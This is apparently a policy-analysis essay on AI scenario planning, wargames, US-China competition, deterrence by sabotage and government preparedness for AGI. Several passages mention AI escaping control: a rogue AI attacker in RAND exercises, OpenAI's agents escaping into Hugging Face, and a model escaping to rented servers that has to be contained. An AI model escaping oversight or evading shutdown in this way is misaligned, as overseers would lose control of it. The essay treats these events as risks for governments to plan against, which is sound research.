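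A script can determine an exercise's result in advance, just as dice can. In Robot Insurgency, the designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and revealed it in the second, so players were almost bound to conclude that they needed better ways to identify attackers. RAND also told its notetakers to look for capabilities and plans that the government lacked. An exercise with those instructions will nearly always produce a list of things to develop, and is unlikely to lead to the conclusion that existing powers are adequate or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

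Some assumptions are harder to spot because they favour a particular actor. In most of these games Americans or Europeans play China, as Americans played the Soviet side in Proud Prophet. These players may give China the motives that their own strategists expect. Organisers can replace them, but the same assumptions will still shape the game if the facilitator rejects the new China team's moves as unrealistic.

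### Repeating games with different rules

Organisers can test for these effects by changing one assumption and keeping the rest the same. For example, to find out whether treaties last longer when states can easily inspect one another's data centres, they could randomly assign each new group to a version with easy inspection or one with difficult inspection. If a treaty survived in 60 per cent of games with easy inspection and 30 per cent with difficult inspection, they would need about 40 games of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

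RAND's first 52 runs took about 27 player-hours each. At that rate, 80 games would take about 2,150 player-hours, roughly 50 percent more than RAND used in its first year. The 52 runs covered nine scenarios, averaging fewer than six runs each. Spreading the runs this way was sensible for finding missing powers and overlooked dangers, but it left too few runs of any one crisis to measure the effect of a rule.

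The same 80 games could also test other assumptions. Half could begin two years before superintelligence and half nine months before, with inspection easy in half of each group and difficult in the rest. If treaties survived more often with easy inspection at both starting dates, the finding would be more useful to a negotiator than one from a single version of the game. If easy inspection helped only with the earlier start, the negotiator would know to begin soon.

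Umpires are easier to test than rules, because the organisers don't need new players. They can send several umpires a written record of the same moves and ask each for a ruling. If half rule that the AI gains control of a laboratory through persuasion and half rule that it doesn't, the organisers should report both results or continue the game from each.

RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again under changed conditions. Players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or critical infrastructure may already be better protected. These runs could show whether what earlier players asked for would help. If a group learns within minutes that a rogue AI is responsible but still can't agree on what to shut down, faster identification will have helped less than the first four groups expected.

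## Comparing states' positions in AI

In RAND's exercise about a race to AGI, a briefing told the players what Beijing was doing, but outside a game somebody has to gather that information. Four American senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for a way to judge whether the United States is keeping up with other countries in AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives instructions for making such comparisons but doesn't rank any real countries.

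### The GAO framework

GAO calls the United States competitive if it performs at least as well as other nations on a chosen outcome, such as higher productivity, better public services or stronger national security. A country can be ahead on one outcome and behind on another, so analysts start by choosing the outcome. They then choose indicators, analyse the data and develop options for policymakers.

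The indicators fall into four groups: science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. GAO also separates drivers, which help cause an outcome, from signals, which are evidence of progress. Research spending can be a driver, and the number of AI patents can be a signal. Governments should be careful about trying to raise signals directly, because a government that pays companies to file AI patents will get more patents but not necessarily better AI.

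GAO describes a hypothetical case in which policymakers want to help their companies export AI. The analysts decide to rank countries by their influence over global technical standards, but problems with the data lead them to consider substitute measures, each less closely tied to that influence than the one it would replace. They plan to count memberships of standards bodies, but only full members of the main international body can vote, so they switch to each country's level of participation. They can't find figures for spending on AI research, so they use all research spending as a share of the economy. For the number of people certified in AI standards, they consider a measure of training for public employees, but it lacks data for most countries on one continent.

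The ranking can also depend on how analysts combine the indicators. Suppose country A scores 9 for research spending and 1 for researchers, while country B scores 5 and 4. A leads by 5 to 4.5 on a simple average, but B leads by about 4.5 to 3 on a geometric mean, which penalises weak scores more heavily. GAO therefore advises analysts to try several methods and to break the totals down so readers can see where each country is strong.

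This approach has much in common with net assessment. Analysts decide which competition matters, can follow trends, and examine their own country's weaknesses as well as its rivals'. But none of the four steps includes working out how a rival will respond. GAO suggests judging policy options by their impact, cost, ease and uncertainty. Analysts could count a rival's response as a source of uncertainty, but they would have to think of including it themselves.

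An index of states' current positions can miss the later effects of a policy such as export controls on chips. Suppose, using invented figures, that China buys four units of American chips a year and makes one unit of its own, with domestic output growing by 20 per cent a year. If the United States bans the sales, Chinese companies invest more and their output grows by 60 per cent a year instead. In the first year the ban cuts China's supply from 5.2 units to 1.6, which would look like a great success in an index. By the fourth year China gets 6.6 units with the ban and would have had 6.1 without it. If its output under the ban grows by only 40 per cent a year, the crossover comes in the sixth year. The ban might still be worthwhile, since several years of reduced supply could matter a great deal, but someone who looked only at the first year would miss the trade-off.

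### The United States and China

Computing power is the clearest American advantage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI chip cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. Those figures are more than a year old and cover only known clusters. The United States and its allies also make most of the specialised equipment for manufacturing advanced chips. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says they hold near-monopolies on many critical components, but that export controls did not cover many of the equipment's sub-systems.

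The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. One way to estimate it is from open-weight models, which anyone can download, because Chinese companies make many of the best ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated four to eight months. Neither figure measures the gap between the countries directly, since some open models are American and some Chinese ones are closed. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

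A fivefold gap in computing power would take much longer to close. If China doubled its stock every year, it would need about 2.3 years to reach the level the United States has today. Several factors could explain why China's models are closer than that. Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, rent computing abroad or train their models on the answers of American ones. Their models may also do better on public tests than in ordinary use, and American companies may keep their best models to themselves for months. An assessor would want to know which of these factors matters most, because a government could stop some of them but not others.

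China has the advantage in energy. GAO cites an estimate that data centres could use up to 9 per cent of American electricity by 2030. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so the same load would take less than 4.5 per cent of its supply. But a data centre also needs chips, and extra power is of little use without enough of them. The United States is more likely to run short of power before chips, and the reverse is true of China. Each country will therefore gain more from its advantage if it can fix its shortage.

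Talent is an American strength that depends partly on China. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the United States attracts the world's most talented AI researchers, while China trains nearly half of those in the top tier. If a Chinese researcher who would have moved to California stays in Beijing, the United States has one fewer researcher and China has one more, so the gap changes by two. Either government could cause this, Beijing by restricting travel or Washington by making visas expensive.

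Adoption is the hardest part to compare. No survey uses the same questions to measure how much work AI does in Chinese and American firms. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, not to reach AGI. China's "AI Plus" programme, launched in 2025, aims for agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027, but local officials have a strong incentive to report that they have met this target even if they have not. The White House's plan describes large American organisations as slow to adopt AI, especially in health care. GAO adds that old computer systems hold back adoption in the public sector.

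Outsiders know more about what the American armed forces are doing with AI than about the results. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that the Pentagon has "very rapidly expanded" its use of the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse data and choose targets. It now runs on several classified networks. Having access to the system does not show that units fight better with it, and the equivalent Chinese information is mostly secret.

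The next step in a net assessment is to ask how the rival judges its own position. If Chan is right, Beijing may worry less about its distance from the best American model than about its dependence on foreign chips and the pace of adoption in its factories. But Chinese companies may have different aims. DeepSeek, which makes some of China's best-known models, says it wants to build AGI. China's AI may come from organisations that are not all following one plan, like the Soviet weapons that Bracken described.

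### Three different competitions

The verdict depends on which competition the assessor has in mind.

| Competition | Who seems to be ahead | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First to AGI | The United States, by months on released models and by more on computing power | Better algorithms that need fewer chips, or a secret Chinese project |
| Widest adoption | Unclear; China may lead in manufacturing | A survey that asks firms in both countries the same questions |
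| Safest control | Neither can show that it is | Independent tests and honest reporting of accidents in both countries |

The third competition gets the least attention. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries compete partly to accumulate net benefits, which are the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. A country that recovers well can then overtake one that moves faster. If a country gains 100 points a year from AI but has a 20 per cent chance each year of an accident that loses it 300, its expected net gain is 40 points a year. A more cautious country that gains 70 points, with a 5 per cent chance of an accident that loses it 200, can expect 60.

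Counting known accidents would be a poor way to compare the two countries. The public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped into Hugging Face because Hugging Face, and then OpenAI, disclosed it. A Chinese company might not disclose a similar event, and the country that reports more accidents could be the one that handles them better.

### Diffusion or the frontier

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known case for the importance of adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies have shifted power between countries mainly by spreading through whole economies. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy partly because its manufacturers applied new machine tools across many industries. Ding attributes this widespread use to the large number of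 ordinary engineers the United States trained.

Others have applied the idea to strategy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the competition will look more like an "AI diffusion marathon" than the sprint to AGI that many national-security officials have in mind. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) agrees that deployment matters most and says that China may already be years ahead. Ding also thinks deployment matters most but has argued nearly the opposite about China, that it is better at producing innovations than at spreading them.

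The dispute with those who favour the frontier is about how fast AI models become more valuable, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the benefit a country gets from AI is the share of its work that uses AI multiplied by the value of each use. If country A uses AI for 20 per cent of its work and country B for 40 per cent, A's models have to be twice as valuable per use for A to match B. If A's models are seven months ahead and the value of each use doubles every year, they are only 1.5 times as valuable, and B benefits more. If the value doubles every four months, they are 3.4 times as valuable, and A benefits more. The two countries benefit equally if it doubles every seven months.

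People who expect AI to automate its own research will also expect very fast doubling and care most about the frontier. Ding's historical cases can't rule this out, because no machine tool could design its own successor or teach people how to use it. But a country could also lead at the frontier while its hospitals, courts and power grids take years to change.

Michael Mazarr thinks both sides pay too little attention to society. RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026) presents his argument that success will be a social challenge as well as a technological one. It builds on a 15-month study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Mazarr (2022) summarised in *The Sources of Societal Competitiveness*. The study found seven qualities behind lasting national success, including national ambition, widely shared opportunity, and a willingness to learn and adapt.

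In an interview with RAND (2026), Mazarr compares Britain with France during the Industrial Revolution. French scientists were just as inventive, he says, but Britain had more private capital and more engineers experimenting with new machines. Later British reforms limited the social damage from industrialization. He thinks AI could strengthen or weaken the same qualities today. For example, China's success with DeepSeek set off a burst of national pride, but people who let AI do their thinking may lose their ambition.

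Mazarr's argument is useful because it covers things that chip counts leave out. But its central qualities are hard to measure in advance. He says of a learning society that "you kind of recognize it when you see it", which is much easier when the country has already won. An assessor could test the idea by scoring countries on the seven qualities at some past date, without knowing how they fared, and then comparing the scores with what happened. His British example also involved 50 to 75 years of reform, and he acknowledges that AI doesn't allow that much time. If a lead in AGI brought a decisive advantage within a few years, slow social strengths might not have time to matter.

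These positions rest on different assumptions about the technology. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay by Jake Sullivan (President Biden's national security adviser) and Tal Feldman, identifies three: whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly, and whether China is really trying to win at the frontier. Two possible answers to each give eight possible worlds. A race to AGI makes most sense in the world where superintelligence is coming, copying is slow and China is racing too. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), Mazarr and Agachi compare six model strategies and look for "no-regret" steps that a government could take before settling such questions.

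### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, starts from the view that a lead in frontier AI could be decisive. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain the ability to dominate it. A state that saw this coming would sabotage the rival's project, first by covert cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Since each state knows this, each has a reason not to seek dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe that something like it already exists.

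Deterrence is the first of three parts of their strategy. The second is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. The third is to compete in less dangerous ways, such as by making more chips and drones at home.

Barnett and Scher objected that the sabotage strategy would require states to have clear red lines and reliable ways of detecting a project, and those objections apply here too. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr also criticised the nuclear analogy. Nuclear weapons deter by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage would have to come first, against a project whose progress and purpose may be unclear.

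The analogy also breaks down over how much the deterred state stands to lose. Let *d* be the chance that a rival detects a project in time, *s* the chance that its sabotage then works, *G* what the racing state gains if it succeeds and *K* what it loses if sabotage stops it. The state is better off not racing only if

*d* × *s* × *K* > (1 − *d* × *s*) × *G*.

If *d* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.5, sabotage stops the project 30 per cent of the time, and *K* has to be more than 2.3 times *G* for deterrence to work. In a nuclear war *K* could be most of a country's cities, but here it might be a few data centres and a year's delay, while *G* is supposed to be dominance over everyone else. Sabotage would then have to be almost certain to stop the project to deter anyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that *K* includes the risk of a wider war, which might well make a government cautious. But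 the saboteur faces that risk too, which makes its threat less believable.

Under this strategy, each side's ability to detect and damage the other's projects would matter as much to a net assessor as its computing power. American companies announce their biggest data centres, so Beijing may find it easier to choose targets than Washington does.

### Companies and shared dangers

Marshall compared two governments that owned their missiles, but the American lead in AI belongs to companies. Washington showed in June 2026 that it could force Anthropic's best models offline, but that doesn't mean it could use them. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, overstates the difference between the two countries when it claims that China can put its technology companies to work for its military tomorrow while the United States has to pass a bill first. American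 law already lets the president give some defence orders priority. Still, the capability a government can call on in a crisis may be much smaller than the national total. The Action Plan recommends agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to cloud computing in an emergency, and an assessor should ask how much computing power those agreements cover.

Ownership makes national totals misleading in another way. An American hospital that runs a Chinese open-weight model on American chips counts toward American adoption, but it may depend on a Chinese company for updates.

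A bigger difficulty is that both countries could lose control of the same technology. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) discusses the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed. The middle columns of the table give one government's payoffs in such a game, using invented numbers. The last two columns add the risk of a loss of control, which would lower each country's payoff by 20 points and has a 10 per cent chance of happening if one country races and a 12 per cent chance if both do.

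| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races | Rival holds back, shared danger | Rival races, shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 |

Racing is always better for a government without the danger, but with it, a government should hold back if its rival does and race only if its rival races. Both governments holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, so which one occurs depends heavily on what each government believes about the other's plans. Net assessors can help because they study the rival's intentions, but they have to count losses that fall on both sides, which a comparison of strengths leaves out.

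Someone who thinks the danger is small would use the middle columns. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) emphasise in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* how much AI could amplify a state's power, which they see as the reason the United States, China and others are investing so heavily.

### When a comparison feeds a race

Publishing an estimate of the gap between two countries can encourage them to race. If Washington announces that China is six months behind, American companies may conclude that they don't have time to pause for safety tests, and Chinese officials may conclude that they need to spend more. An announcement that China is ahead could have the same effect. As with the missile gap, companies and officials seeking money stand to gain from the more alarming figure. In its July 2025 commentary on the Action Plan, CNAS favours extending the American advantage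 but warns that "words matter" when officials publicly call for dominance.

Keeping comparisons secret would not solve the problem, because people would still make claims about the race without them. A sound comparison can also show that a gap has been exaggerated, as satellite photographs did with the missile gap in 1961. The most valuable correction today might be about China's intentions. If Beijing is not racing to AGI, American companies that cut corners to beat it are taking risks for very little benefit.

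Assessors could look for signs that a government is racing. A government that was racing would probably gather its scarce chips in one place, merge rival projects and impose strict secrecy. The AI Futures Project found no sign of a merger in China when it checked AI 2027 against events. Suppose an analyst thinks a Chinese race is as likely as not, and that finding no sign of a merger is three times as likely if there is no race as if there is one. Her estimate of the chance of a race should then fall from 50 to 25 per cent, but not to zero, because a secret merger would also leave no public sign.

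Even a sound correction can come too late, as it did with the missile gap. It is more likely to affect policy if it comes before governments sign contracts and make promises. Publishing a range, such as "three to eight months behind, depending on the measure", would also help because it is harder to misuse than a single number, though less useful in a speech.

### What the Action Plan recommends

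In July 2025, four months after the Pentagon closed its Office of Net Assessment, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which calls for "AI net assessments". It recommends that the Pentagon, together with the Director of National Intelligence, regularly update assessments of how far the national-security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI. Officials would then adapt their own programmes in response. The recommendation covers national-security agencies' use of AI tools, not progress at the frontier or in the wider economy, so it is narrower than Breaking Defense's description of the Pentagon's task as assessing adversaries' progress in AI.

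Other parts of the plan fill some of that gap. One recommends collecting intelligence on foreign frontier projects. Another would have the Commerce Department's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition. That autumn, CAISI published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models behind American models in performance, cost and security.

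CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *Trump's Plan for AI* that the plan's key proposals are only proposals, not orders. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on more than half of the plan's 103 recommendations, though progress could mean anything from a first meeting to a finished assessment.

Even if officials carry out all three recommendations, the result could fall short of a net assessment. The Pentagon could learn from a comparison of adoption levels whether China's forces use more AI, but not what those forces expect to gain from it or how they would react if US forces adopted it faster. It also matters who does the assessment. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy which, according to The Cipher Brief, states that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly.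 Officials carrying out that strategy may find it hard to report that the United States is already well ahead, or that it has adopted some systems too fast.

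## How scenario work has entered AI policy

Before a scenario can affect policy, officials have to read it or play through it. A department may then change a plan, and a ministry or legislature may change a budget or a rule. Public evidence that officials have read AI scenarios is easy to find, but evidence that a scenario changed a plan or a law is much harder to find.

### What officials have read and used

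In May 2025, weeks after AI 2027 was published, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo, asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. The interview is good evidence that the scenario got Vance's attention, but Douthat raised the question of a pause, and Vance's answer was not a policy decision.

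In Britain, the Government Office for Science reports that its 2023 scenarios are in regular demand and that departments have used them widely to test policies. The office has an interest in saying so, and the foreword and introduction name no department or policy that changed as a result. The scenarios deliberately leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add their own policies and see how they would fare. Each department therefore has to work out what a scenario means for its own decisions.

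The office's guidance suggests six exercises, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Officials ask, for example, where their plan fails in each scenario, what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching, and whether the plan makes some futures more likely. They can also choose a desirable 2030 and work backwards to the present.

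A department that wrote down its answers would have a record of how a scenario changed a plan. For example, officials might find that a retraining scheme failed in Transformation Economy because it relied on employers to pay, so they might move the cost to the state. The drafts from before and after that change, with a note of the workshop, would be much better evidence of the scenario's effect than a statement that departments use the scenarios. The office also wants all departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline. That should make their plans more consistent, but they could all overlook the same future, such as one with very capable AI that few organisations use.

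In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) coded national AI strategies for eight foresight methods and found scenario development in 55 per cent of them. Expert panels appeared in 80 per cent, and horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change, in 65 per cent.

The 55 per cent figure probably overstates how many governments built scenarios. The coders counted a method as present even if a document used it without naming it, so a few paragraphs about possible futures might have been enough. The paper gives the sample size only as "15-20" strategies, but its table lists 20 countries, which would make 55 per cent 11 strategies. If the coders had inferred the method in four of those, seven strategies, or 35 per cent, would have used it openly. The researchers chose the countries for variety and not at random, so the share may not hold for the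 more than 60 countries with AI strategies.

All the strategies in the table date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so the count is weak evidence of how governments have responded to recent AI scenarios. A government can also describe several futures in a strategy and then ignore them when it sets its budget.

### RAND's advice on using forecasts

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues urge planners to prepare for AGI as they would for a military contingency. They recommend starting with measures that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test models. When to take other measures depends on the kind of policy.

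| Kind of policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | When a model demonstrates a dangerous capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it |
| Research, computing and talent | Continuously | These investments take years to mature, and stopping and starting is costly |
| Jobs and training | When officials observe effects on work, wages or productivity | Officials can measure these effects and adjust their response |

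To act on the first row, a government needs access to models before their release. The third row assumes that disruption takes years, but Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI could displace workers too suddenly for retraining to help, and that governments need to prepare better unemployment insurance and training programmes in advance. It therefore makes sense to pass the law that authorises the spending early and wait for evidence before spending the money.

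They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. An official who knows that some event has a 20 per cent chance of happening can't tell from that whether a proposed policy would change the chance. The official could tell by comparing two forecasts, one with the policy and one without it.

Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress will continue, though at varying rates. They recognise that long stagnation is possible and would change the questions policymakers face, but their report doesn't develop a scenario for it. A planner who wants measures that work in every future would need to test them against long stagnation too.

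Language models did most of the drafting from the lead researcher's outlines and direction. The team started with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro and later added Claude Opus 4.5. People reviewed the drafts, checked the facts and directed the revisions, and each co-author checked every reference. They found that the models had invented some papers, misattributed quotations and overstated how confident sources were. The team saw no sign that these errors favoured one side, but it also watched for blind spots the models might share, which are harder to catch than a false citation because a reviewer has to notice a missing argument.

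### Testing two of the triggers

Sarma and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on events that would make them reassess their plans. Their two examples are AI systems showing that they can complete multiweek software projects on their own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. In either case, planners would have to revise any assumption that AGI is far away.

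If "multiweek" means at least two working weeks, the first threshold is 80 hours. METR's minimum estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 was 16 hours, so the horizon would have to double about 2.3 times to reach 80. That would happen around the end of 2026 if each doubling took four months, or in October 2026 if each took 89 days. If planners required an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon was a quarter as long, AI would reach the threshold in August 2027 at four months per doubling. AI may therefore be close to the trigger, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

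The words "on their own" are also a difficulty. In September 2026 Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. A single demonstration would prove little. If a model had a 10 per cent chance of finishing a three-week project, a company that tried 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success to announce. A usable trigger would have to specify the success rate, the type of project and how much help people could give.

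The most relevant figure for the second trigger comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised that work. On this measure, AI has not yet reached the trigger's 50 per cent mark. But *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. An official who used code as the measure would conclude that AI had passed the mark months ago.

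Even when people agree on a unit of work, they can interpret the result differently. Suppose a laboratory has 80 tasks that take an hour each and 20 that take 20 hours each, and AI does all the short ones. It has automated 80 per cent of the tasks but only 17 per cent of the hours. Or suppose researchers keep running the same 100 experiments while AI adds 150 cheap ones. AI now runs 60 per cent of the experiments, although it has replaced none of the researchers' work.

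Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate who led the work, and errors in those ratings could substantially change the estimated share. As an example with invented error rates, if the models wrongly credited Claude with 10 per cent of the work that people led and missed 5 per cent of the work that Claude led, a reported share of 26 per cent would mean a true share of about 19 per cent. If they wrongly credited Claude with only 2 per cent but missed 30 per cent, the true share would be about 35 per cent. Outside researchers could check the ratings by rating a random sample themselves. With 400 pieces of work of equal size, they could estimate a share near 50 per cent to within about five points.

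But they would need the company's permission. Sarma and colleagues accept that the developers hold the best data and may not want to share it, because of competition and fear of regulation. If the trigger led to new rules, a company would also have a reason to report a low figure. The trigger doesn't specify whether it is met when one company passes 50 per cent or only when the field as a whole does.

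There may be little time to settle these points. Anthropic's figure would pass 50 per cent in February 2027 if it kept rising by the same number of points each month, or in October 2026 if it followed an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances this quickly.

Their chapter on strategy is more cautious about triggers than their summary. It advises against treating indicators as "trip wires" that start an automatic response, because AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years without any dramatic change in policy. A trigger that only starts a review is compatible with this advice, but officials can easily ignore such a trigger unless someone has the duty to hold the review, and neither example assigns that duty.

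### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

Governments also need to know what they should be able to do when a warning comes. In an August 2026 paper, Mengesha and colleagues propose using capability-based planning to work this out. Defence planners use this approach to decide what a force must be able to do across many situations, without predicting which one will occur.

The team began with four kinds of danger: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each, they chose three features with two possible values each. For cyberattacks, the features were whether the attack was intended, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether the attack needed human approval. This gave eight combinations per danger, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each, preferring the more severe if several did. That would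 make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

This procedure is meant to stop planners from writing many scenarios about the same threat. An older US set of 15 national planning scenarios included 12 about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from the set.

The team then listed 65 capabilities, each defined as an action and a target, such as containing a model's deployment or containing the computing power it runs on. If a model escaped to rented servers, containing its computing power would presumably mean making the cloud company cut off those servers.

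Next they rated capabilities against scenarios. Raters first decide whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then give their reasons and score the capability's effectiveness and its harm to others, each on a three-point scale. Finally, a government chooses a rule for deciding which capabilities matter most.

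| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

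Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government might therefore be able to start preparing before it decides how much risk to accept. But four of the five rules use the same test of effectiveness, so some of their agreement comes from that shared test. Under the fifth rule, "decisive only", which uses a stricter test, mobilising institutions counted in just 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing deployment came first with 32 per cent.

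The team judged that governments would have to prepare in advance all but one of the 13 capabilities it rated. It put the gap between what the scenarios demand and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control, 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all were ready would be 28 per cent.

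Mengesha and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would involve 1,820 pairs with up to five judgements each, or up to 9,100 judgements per rater. They tried language models as raters but recommend checking them against experts first.

Raters assume that the government acts in good faith, which is reasonable for a pandemic or a cyberattack. It is less so for a scenario about concentration of power, where the government may be the danger and its ability to cut off models or computing power could make things worse. The score for harm to others accounts for some of this risk, but critics of emergency powers would want raters to consider a government that abuses those powers.

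The paper criticises the British risk register for its cut-offs for time and likelihood, and also for treating AI as a chronic risk that puts slow pressure on other risks, rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues find the opposite fault in the government's AI scenarios, which describe whole worlds without setting out what the state would need to do in them. This is accurate but a little harsh, since the Government Office for Science meant departments to do that work. The stronger complaint is that no body seems to be responsible for it across departments.

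Mengesha and colleagues want Britain's National Capabilities Assessment to use a set of AI scenarios. The Cabinet Office led the assessment in 2026, and it examined 23 capabilities for responding to emergencies. As first steps, they propose naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which AI companies and allied regulators it could call on. Their method doesn't indicate when to act, so a government would still need triggers like RAND's, but better defined.

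### The Pentagon's steering committee

The clearest case of a legislature requiring officials to think about AI's future is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, a provision of the US defence policy act that ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its members are senior defence officials, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, its job includes shaping the department's strategy for advanced AI. When House and Senate negotiators published their compromise text in December 2025, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described a panel that would study the military implications of AGI.

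The act creates a duty to plan, but that doesn't mean a plan exists. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary published three months after the deadline, states that senior officials "will formulate" policy through the committee. This describes the committee's mandate but doesn't establish whether it has met or produced anything. Outsiders can't judge whether the committee uses scenarios until it publishes a strategy or reports to Congress.

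In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by the same date and in nearly the same words as the committee provision. The texts are so similar that the provision almost certainly came from his bill or a shared draft. Congress replaced "general intelligence" in the title with the vaguer "futures".

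It is much less clear where the idea behind the bill came from. AI 2027 had appeared four months earlier, and RAND had been running its crisis exercises since the spring, but the timing alone doesn't connect either to the bill. The idea could also have come from advocates. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, ARI, which lobbies for AI regulation, lists the committee among its successes. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would go further, making the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for preparing the department for AGI.

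### Citing a scenario and following one

The real events that Lieu cited, the escape of OpenAI's agents and the June export directive, explain the House bill on emergency shutdowns well enough. One could easily give scenario work too much credit for the bill, because it came a year after RAND's 2025 Robot Insurgency exercise, in which the players in all four runs wanted a way to shut down selected machines and infrastructure.

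The bill's contents also suggest that its drafters didn't work from the exercise, because the order in the bill doesn't apply to the owners of the machines that players wanted to stop. The case for influence would be stronger if the bill had included the unusual details that players asked for, even if nobody had cited RAND.

A citation is better evidence of influence than timing, but officials can cite a study to support something they had already decided. For example, the CIA's reports on the Soviet economy supported a policy that Reagan had favoured before he took office. An investigator would therefore want to compare drafts from before and after officials read the scenario, and ask the drafters why they made each change. Scoblic used roughly this method to trace the Coast Guard's ideas from its workshops to its later decisions.

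The AI Futures Project has proposed a method that could leave such a record. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* advises people with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The group believes that this would be difficult for many proposals for managing AGI, and it is writing a scenario alongside its own policy recommendations to test them.

Someone who tried this with the House bill would soon find that the order doesn't cover copies running on another company's servers. If the drafter then extended the order to cloud companies and recorded why, that would be a documented example of a scenario changing a rule. But the drafter could also write an easy story in which the developer still controls every copy, so it would be better to let an opponent of the bill choose how the story begins.
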